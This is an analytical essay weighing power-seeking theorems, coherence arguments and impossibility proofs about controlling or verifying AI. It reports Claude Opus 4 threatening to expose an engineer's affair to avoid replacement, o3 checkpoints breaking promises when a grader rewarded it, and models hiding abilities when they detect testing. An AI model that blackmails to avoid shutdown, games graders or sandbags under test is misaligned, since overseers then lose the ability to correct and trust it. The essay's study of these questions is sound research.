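Suppose an agent has two actions. The first leads to outcome A, and the second leads to a choice between B and C. The agent stays in the outcome it reaches and keeps collecting that outcome's reward. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

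Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the reasoning with the video game Pac-Man. The possible outcomes are death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and death gets the 10 in only two of them. In either of those two, swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry the best outcome, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each assignment that favours death therefore yields two that favour survival, and the four produced this way are all different.

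### The general theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this argument to Markov decision processes, the framework behind Q-learning. Here each state has a fixed reward, and γ is again the discount on future rewards. The paper, whose lead author is the same Alex Turner who disputed that reward is the optimisation target, defines the power of a state s as

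POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula averages over a distribution of reward functions. V* is the highest expected total of discounted rewards from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction before B and C has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

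The main theorems compare sets of possible futures. Suppose that, once we relabel the states, the futures open to the agent after action A include a copy of those open after action B, and the agent can reach these futures in no other way. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations make A optimal as make B optimal. Models of an agent that people can switch off usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so it offers only one future. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most permutations therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

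An action that leads to a more powerful state can still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal twice as often, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

### When designers choose the reward

Now suppose the designers want outcome A, so they assign a reward of 1 to A and a reward of 0 to B and C. An optimal agent always takes the first action. The theorem is still true, since two of the three ways to assign the reward of 1 favour the second action. But the designers did not assign it at random, so the 2/3 figure can't be used to predict what this agent will do.

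Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They note that "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this difficulty needs a separate argument.

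In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations of his values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

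Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. It is more plausible that an agent would regard these states as much the same than that developers could make it safe by offering it a Dreamland. But if the agent does regard them as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

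The three-outcome example has the same weakness. If we divide A into three versions with separate random rewards, the chance that the second action is optimal falls from 2/3 to 2/5. Whether to divide A depends on which differences the agent cares about, and the argument was supposed to work without that information.

### The missing premises

To conclude that advanced AI will seek power over people, the argument needs at least three bridge premises:

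1. Training produces a system that pursues some goal, and does so well enough for the theorems to apply.
2. The goals that training produces are spread widely enough that what most permutations favour is a good guide to what the system will do.
3. Power in the formal sense means power over people, and the system will want enough of it to be dangerous.

Turner and Tadepalli address the first premise by replacing optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from an outcome A to the other outcomes if, whenever its settings make it choose A, a certain rearrangement of those settings makes it choose something else. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead away from A as lead to it. For example, a procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, but one that reads a number from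 1 to 6 and chooses A only on a 1 is, and five of its six settings lead away from A.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards, so it cannot be retargeted to other rooms. An agent trained with an algorithm that explores better might stay in the first room for a key because the key is worth more than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave. They expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, which is plausible because developers want methods that work for many tasks.

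Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't require agents to be optimal, but it does not establish the first premise. They say they are speculating when they suggest that different rewards would give a trained agent different internal goals. Their conclusion also still concerns most settings of the reward function, while designers choose a particular one.

The result also depends on what the settings attach rewards to. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first actions and will die unless it chooses to climb down a ladder. Most settings that attach rewards to first actions favour one of the other four, so the player dies, while most settings that attach rewards to final outcomes favour the ladder.

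### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address the second premise in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for instance, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one goal, drawn uniformly at random from this set.

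The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose carrying on lets it reach nine states that it can revisit indefinitely. It would collect the reward of any of these states repeatedly, but the reward for shutdown only once. Shutdown is therefore optimal only if its reward is higher than that of each of the nine states. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training data equally well, because the swap affects only states that did not appear in training. Each goal that favours shutdown has nine such counterparts, so at least 90% of goals favour avoiding it. With n revisitable states, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

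The proof assumes that the agent weights future reward heavily enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one, and that it cannot return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training. It also assumes that no reward is negative. If the agent lost one point per step in every state, an optimal agent would shut down to end the losses.

The uniform draw is the least realistic assumption. It implies that we can learn nothing from training about which unfamiliar states the agent will value, much as the parody about overfitting implied that we can learn nothing from training about unfamiliar sums. CoinRun is a counterexample. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent kept running to the end of the level, so its behaviour in training was a good guide to what it did in new levels. Krakovna and Kramar show what would follow if goals were random outside the training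 data, but they don't show that goals are random there. They list the uniform draw among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely these are to hold.

Thorstad expects the goals of capable systems to be much better than random. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match its conduct. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested often broke explicit promises when they believed the grader rewarded doing so.

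*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for the second premise without relying on counting. It says that a schemer would earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. This claim is about how training proceeds, so experiments could support or undermine it regardless of what most reward functions favour.

### Formal power and power over people

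In the formal definition, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek such power to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when this happens.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which power is not a contest. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, which is the situation people worried about AI have in mind.

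Even then, how much power an agent wants matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it values the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly. The theorems rank options by how well they serve a given goal, but do not show that an agent would accept a catastrophe to get the better option.

### What follows if goals really are random

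In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is wise to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take time and might fail. Likewise, an AI that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources.

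Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and keep more choices open for later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. He concludes that these results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default.

Tarsney is more favourable to convergence. He represents an agent's position as the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about from it. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival can fit this pattern because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which leads to much the same outcome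 as being destroyed.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can always predict which option an agent is more likely to choose in such cases. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first option, which has an expected value of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which has an expected value of 3/5 rather than 1/2.

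The case for convergence is strongest when an agent could gain near-absolute power, because that power would let it achieve almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power than about one with many strong rivals. He does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, so the second premise remains open.

### Turner's reassessment and evidence from trained models

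In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli wrote that their theory suggested sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would produce agents that tend to seek power over the world. By 2024 Turner had changed his mind about what the theorems contribute. In his essay against counting arguments for scheming, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited the two power-seeking papers as evidence. He also wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems because he thought of reinforcement learning as a way to create reward maximisers.

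Turner objected to using a count of possibilities to predict what training will produce. He did not report an error in the proofs. He remained worried about other dangers, including people turning AI models into autonomous agents and giving them large projects.

Experiments on trained models can test the conclusion directly, because a trained model already has whatever goals training gave it. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where the model read emails indicating that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. This is an attempt to gain power over a person, and it counts as evidence with or without a theorem about reward functions. But Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would act this way in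 ordinary use.

The blackmail doesn't confirm the theorems either. The model might have learned the behaviour from human stories about blackmail or about machines that resist being switched off, and that explanation doesn't depend on how many reward functions favour survival. To test Krakovna and Kramar's premise more directly, researchers could train many agents on the same task from different random starting points, then give each the option to shut down in an unfamiliar situation. If the agents' goals were random outside the training data, the share that avoided shutdown should be at least about n/(n + 1).

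## Check whether coherence theorems mean what their words suggest

The power-seeking theorems start with an agent that already has a goal. Coherence arguments are meant to show why a capable AI would have one. The reasoning is that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximising a single consistent quantity. The theorems behind these arguments use "utility", "preference" and "coherent" in technical senses that are much weaker than the everyday ones.

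### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists its four hypotheses, called axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
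- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and another mixture is worse.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

If all four hold, some function u gives each outcome ω a number, its utility, such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

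Σ L(ω)·u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)·u(ω)

Here L(ω) is the probability of ω under L, so each side is an expected utility.

Suppose Ben prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and Paris to staying at home. We can set the utility of Rome to 1 and of home to 0. If Ben is indifferent between Paris for certain and an 80% chance of Rome (otherwise home), then Paris has a utility of 0.8. The theorem then implies that he will prefer a 50% chance of Paris, worth 0.4, to a 35% chance of Rome, worth 0.35.

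The number 0.8 summarises Ben's preferences. It does not measure his pleasure, and he need never have thought of it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the same point about a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and never meets one in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe these choices equally well, and the administrator may have no price in mind.

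The axioms also don't specify what the agent wants. As the philosopher Johanna Thoma explains, expected utility theory only rules out certain combinations of preferences.

### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason to expect this, using examples in which inconsistent preferences cost money.

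In the simplest example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They are about to get a mushroom slice and pay a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept free swaps to onions and back to mushrooms, which leaves them where they started but a penny poorer. This is a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

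The independence axiom provides a subtler example. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) > 0.9·u($5 million). The second requires 0.45·u($5 million) > 0.5·u($1 million), and doubling both sides gives the opposite inequality.

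To exploit these preferences, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings and a coin toss. The player gets nothing if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player gets $1 million for certain with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the toss, the player faces the second pair of gambles and pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin then lands tails, the player faces the first pair and pays another penny to move it back. But a player who foresaw the second payment would not make the first, so the trick works only on a player who fails to look ahead.

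The full argument about AI has four steps:

1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently capable AI as maximising expected utility.
4. Such an AI will pursue its goals relentlessly, gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

Yudkowsky's essay is more careful than this summary. It describes its examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs, and it concludes only that an advanced AI would probably look to us like an expected utility maximiser.

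### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects step 1. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley goes through the theorems people cite for it and finds that none of them states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from the axioms and does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Yudkowsky's essay cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. That theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

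An agent that always has to choose something can still violate completeness, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Suppose Clara has two job offers, A in Lisbon and B in Oslo, and prefers neither. Let A+ be the Lisbon job with an extra €500 a year. If Clara were indifferent between A and B, the extra money would make her prefer A+ to B. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, while A+ needs a higher utility than A.

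Clara could lose out in two trades. She holds A+, and someone offers to swap it for B. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. Someone then offers to swap B for A, and she may accept again. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with A when she could have kept A+.

But her preferences don't require her to make both trades. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. Clara has turned down A+, and A is worse than A+, so she keeps B. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she does not prefer A to B.

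Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason ahead about what it will do. Critics object that real agents rarely know what offers are coming. An agent can follow the rule just by remembering past offers, but if Clara doesn't know what is coming, she might swap A+ for B, see the Oslo job disappear, and have only A left. That loss comes from missing information rather than from the gap in her preferences, since an agent with complete preferences can have the same bad luck.

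The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design agents that do not resist being switched off. If capable agents had to have complete preferences, that approach would fail.

### Whether the definition is too narrow

In the discussion of Thornley's essay, one critic objected to its definition of a coherence theorem. Yudkowsky had used the term loosely, for any result showing that an agent will look consistent in some way if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Another critic said the essay's reasoning would also show that there are "no voting impossibility theorems", since those have assumptions too.

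Thornley answered that the result will either be false or fail to support the conclusion about AI, however one specifies the behaviour and the consistency. For example, one can prove that an agent with a price for every possible swap will lose money if its preferences are circular. But having a price for every swap already assumes completeness, and the proof rules out only circular preferences.

Coherence theorems exist, as the critics say, but Thornley is right that they do not establish step 1. The argument also needs completeness as a premise, and evidence that training produces it.

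Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, consider a world without chance in which an agent acts until a fixed final time and only the final state has value. They prove, without using trades or exploiters, that some policies cannot be optimal unless every final state is equally valuable.

Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other each minute, but always stays where it is. If its policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as valuable as the hall, because the robot could go from the kitchen to the hall and does not. By the same reasoning, the hall must be at least as valuable as the kitchen. This applies to every pair of rooms, so all three must be equally valuable.

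The general proof works backwards from the final time. The value of a state is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. If, at a given time, the policy moves to A rather than B from one state and to B rather than A from another, it can be optimal only if A and B have equal value. The final states that the policy reaches from A and B must then also have equal value. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have the same value.

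Wentworth and Lorell note that the result extends to approximately optimal policies, which answers the objection that real agents are never perfect. But they also say that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof", and most real agents face such uncertainty. The theorem assigns a number to every final state, so it assumes completeness too. A robot with preferential gaps between all three rooms could also stay where it is without choosing anything worse by its own standards. Wentworth and Lorell reply to such critics that coherence concerns the preferences an agent's choices reveal, whatever other preferences the agent may have.

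### Every policy maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah challenged step 4. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument, which begins with the observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function. To construct one, let h be everything that has happened so far and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

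We can describe any agent as a utility maximiser by choosing a utility function that, at each step, gives 1 for the action the agent takes and 0 for any other. The agent then earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. This works even for a robot that twitches on the floor for no reason. The robot maximises expected utility in this sense, but it does not gather resources or resist being switched off. So being able to represent an AI as a utility maximiser does not tell us that it is dangerous.

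This seems to contradict Thornley, who argues that some agents cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, but the two arguments define outcomes differently. Clara's preferences are over a fixed list of jobs, and no utility function over that list represents them. Shah's construction can count every detail of an agent's history as part of the outcome, so even the pizza buyer may have wanted exactly that sequence of swaps, just as a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then home has not been cheated.

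Wentworth and Lorell accept that any policy is optimal if one can choose the rewards freely at every step. They reply that coherence is about whether an agent maximises utility over something specific, such as the state of the world at a later time. That makes coherence a substantial claim, but a commenter on their theorem asked why a superintelligence should be that kind of agent. The commenter complained that people switch between the harmless claim that an AI is "representable as a utility-maximiser" and the alarming claim that it works like one internally.

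One defender of the coherence argument replied to Shah that reinforcement learning usually scores agents on later outcomes, so it would eliminate an agent that valued going round in circles. Someone answered that this is a legitimate reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes, but it is a separate premise about training. Shah thinks people may well build goal-directed systems, but he objects to the claim that the theorems show they must.

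Even an AI that cares about outcomes may care about only a narrow range of them. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will…* gives the example of a chess program that plays far better than any human but considers only legal moves, so it never tries to hack its way out of the game.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace makes two replies to Shah. First, coherence can matter by making some kinds of behaviour more likely, even if it makes none impossible. Second, an agent whose behaviour looks coherent may still be incoherent inside.

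Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could say the program simply likes agreeing to offers. But suppose that internally it wants a better membership and wants to save money, and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it has a reason to change, because it is giving away money it wants to keep. Its developers also have a reason to fix it, and more consistent programs may outcompete it.

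Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to want roughly what it wanted before, but to pursue it with less waste. An assistant that weighed money inconsistently would probably start weighing it consistently, rather than start valuing one exact sequence of purchases. So pressure towards coherence would usually make agents more goal-directed.

This answers the strongest reading of Shah's argument, that we can infer nothing from coherence about what an AI will do. But Grace's claim is a hypothesis about how agents develop, and no theorem proves it. It applies only to systems with something like internal preferences, and she acknowledges that it is unclear which systems qualify. She also does not know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices about $1 million and $5 million, despite hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

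### Measurements on trained models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models' answers fitted a utility function better and contained fewer circular preferences. This is close to coherence in the theorem's sense, since circular preferences violate transitivity.

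A good fit is weaker evidence of completeness. The fitted function gives each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number, and the chance of choosing one outcome over another is the chance that a draw from the first outcome's curve is higher than a draw from the second's. Suppose A+ has a mean of 1 and A a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The function then predicts that a model will almost always choose A+ over A, but choose A+ over B only 52% of the time and A over B 48%. Clara might answer in much the same way if someone made her choose, so a good fit does not rule out preferential gaps.

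The experiment also measured answers to questions, while step 4 needs evidence about what models do over a long task. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it learned from human writing which ones people consider worse, without trying to bring any of them about.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "coherence" to mean something quite different in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split the errors of reasoning models into bias, which is the same across repeated attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it is variance. They call errors more incoherent when variance makes up a larger share, and they found that this share grew as models reasoned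 for longer.

A forum critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper switches between this technical definition of "incoherence" and the word's ordinary meaning. One of the paper's authors replied that the term had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that the team planned to revise the text. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argued that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion, because something unrelated to the models tested could also explain the results.

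Choices can have low variance without being coherent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and vice versa. Someone who always chooses onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms and mushrooms over onions has no variance but violates transitivity. Someone who is indifferent between two toppings and tosses a coin satisfies all four axioms, but their order varies from day to day. Variance that grows over long reasoning is evidence that some failures will be erratic rather than systematic, but it does not show whether a model's preferences fit a utility function.

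## Check what an impossibility proof rules out

People use coherence theorems to argue about what a capable AI must be like, and impossibility proofs to argue that its developers can never do certain things, such as verify that it is safe. The impossibility proofs usually rule out a guarantee that covers every possible case. An argument from these proofs that alignment is hopeless also needs the premise that safety requires such a guarantee.

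### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If someone had a checker that could, they could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists.

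Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a certain feature in their behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that feature. Such a procedure would solve Turing's halting problem. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program prints "boom". To find out whether a program T stops, we could give the checker a second program that runs T silently and then prints "boom". The second program prints "boom" exactly when T stops, so the checker's answer would settle the question. The theorem covers only what programs do, so it doesn't apply to questions about their code, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to decide.

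Both theorems rule out a single procedure that works for every program. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Every checker fails on some program, but another checker can get that program right. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

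### The containment proof

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) replace "boom" with harm to humans. Their program runs T and then a routine that harms people, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. To apply this to a single machine, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. They conclude that total containment is impossible.

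The ability to run any program does not by itself make a machine's harmfulness undecidable. For example, a computer that can run any program might be connected to the outside world only through a small device that passes on only legal chess moves. No method can always predict whether the computer will produce a move, but proving that only legal chess moves get out requires checking only the device. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restrictions tight enough for formal verification would stop a superintelligence from helping with problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be true, but it is a claim about usefulness that computability theory doesn't establish.

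The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than the everyday one. A control strategy must block the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A machine that stays switched off therefore doesn't count as contained, and neither does one that may act only when its overseers have proved the action harmless. Both arrangements would protect people, but they would also block some harmless actions. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, worried that nobody could tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had already stopped the AI. A deadline solves that problem if the AI stays blocked when no answer arrives in time.

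In the proof, all harm comes from one labelled routine. A guard could therefore run the program step by step and halt it when it calls that routine, without predicting what the program will do. Real harm has no such label and may be very hard to recognise in time, but the halting problem doesn't cause that difficulty.

Press coverage went further than the proof. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, calls it "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI", but later makes the narrower claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. ScienceAlert asked how likely it is that humans could control a superintelligence and answered "Almost definitely not".

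The published paper is more careful than its title. Unlike the first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), it explains that some programs are predictable, though not all are. It also acknowledges that approximate methods might detect harmful machines with an arbitrarily small error rate. If that rate were one in a trillion, few people would call the machines uncontrollable.

CSER replied that designers can choose which programs to build. They could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and they could make its code easier to verify. This answers the claim of impossibility, but developers who built only what they could verify would have to give up the most capable systems of 2026, because engineers have verified a hand-written operating system but not a large trained network. CSER also warned that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice even when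 no theorem rules out predicting them.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. No general method can identify them. The best known machine with five states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and in 2021 nobody knew whether another five-state machine could beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that none can. The general problem is still undecidable. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, this does not rule out an answer for a given number of states, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the number grows.

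### Tests that cannot give certainty

Developers usually test a model for safety rather than try to prove that it is safe. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that testing can at best give an illusion of safety. A model might have learned the rule "tell humans the truth", or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Everything the model does before that date fits both rules. The date has passed without an AI takeover, but the argument works with any later date.

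The same argument applies to bridges, since every inspection of a bridge now standing is consistent with the hypothesis that the bridge will carry traffic until 2030 and then collapse. This is the problem of induction, which shows that no finite set of observations makes a prediction certain, but not that observations provide no evidence.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 test answers without a lie. A model that lied at random in 1% of its answers would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing this, so the tests are strong evidence against that kind of dishonesty. But a model that lies only after gaining power would also pass, so the tests can't distinguish it from an honest one, just as years of good data couldn't distinguish the Bayesian imitator's two candidates. Which of the two models is more likely depends on other things, such as which rules training tends to produce and what researchers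 can find inside the network.

Arvan's case is stronger for AI than it would be for bridges because, as he points out, language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and have hidden their abilities. This is a reason to distrust good test results, but the evidence for it comes from experiments, and further experiments can measure how often it happens.

He also claims his proof shows that attempts to look inside models will fail. But the two rules differ internally, because the second requires a mechanism that detects when the model has gained power. In an ordinary program, a reader could find the line of code that does this. Researchers can't yet reliably find such mechanisms in large networks, but that is a limit of current methods and not a consequence of the proof.

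Arvan concludes that a misaligned model would probably hide until it could do harm. The fact that infinitely many rules fit the data does not support "probably", which requires a probability measure over those rules. One of his own examples, Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, counts against the conclusion because it threatened a philosophy professor long before it had any power. He proposes aligning AI as societies align people, through police, military and social practices. But the evidence that these work is also past behaviour, which is consistent with people obeying the law only until the police lose control. If a lack of certainty makes safety tests an illusion, it makes his remedy an illusion too.

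### Safe policies with no volume

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility", each supposedly enough to show that alignment cannot succeed. It opens with an "Enumeration Paradox". We use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules we want a system to follow, but teaching it a rule safely requires examples that only a complete list could supply. By the same reasoning, no network could learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for what a cat looks like.

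The geometric pillar is a theorem that robustly safe networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in parameter space, just as a line takes up no area on a page. In the proof, each network has a safety margin that varies continuously with its parameters, and is safe if the margin is at least ε. The next step is the claim that an arbitrarily small change can always push a safe network's margin below ε. This can happen when the margin is exactly ε, but not when it is larger. If ε is 0.1 and the margin is 0.5, for example, continuity guarantees that all sufficiently small changes leave the network safe.

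A small example refutes the theorem. Suppose a network outputs wx + b for inputs x between 0 and 1, and any output above 0 counts as unsafe. If w is between −1 and 1 and b is between −3 and −2, the output never exceeds −1. These safe settings fill a rectangle with an area of 2.

Another theorem in the preprint extends the result to policies that are allowed some errors, at any tolerance. At a tolerance of 100%, every policy qualifies, so the theorem would imply that the whole space has measure zero. The proof reverses an inclusion by treating policies with a larger permitted error as a subset of those with a smaller one. Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing a hazard. The preprint presents this as support, but if such policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

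Even a set that really has measure zero can be easy to reach. Suppose training minimises x² + y² by gradient descent. The minimum is a single point, (0, 0), and a random starting point has probability zero of landing on it, but with a step size of 1/2, training reaches it in one step from anywhere in the plane. Yao rules this out with an axiom that training paths starting outside the safe set almost never enter it, which is nearly the theorem's conclusion. Paths drawn without regard to a target usually miss it, but the training objective determines the path training takes. The dimension of the safe set does not settle whether that objective leads towards safe behaviour.

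### Worst-case hardness

The computational argument rests on firmer mathematics. Yao shows that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, one counterexample, in this case an unsafe input, proves that the answer is "no", and a computer can check it quickly. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of this kind. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no method solves every instance of them quickly.

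The proof starts from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and checking that is coNP-complete.

A formula might be false for just one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof works only if the permitted error rate is below 1/2ᵐ. The range of error rates it covers, the hard region, therefore shrinks as m grows. It includes one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all of the roughly 540 million 29-bit inputs. Yao thinks society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion and mistakenly places this figure well inside the hard region for complex systems.

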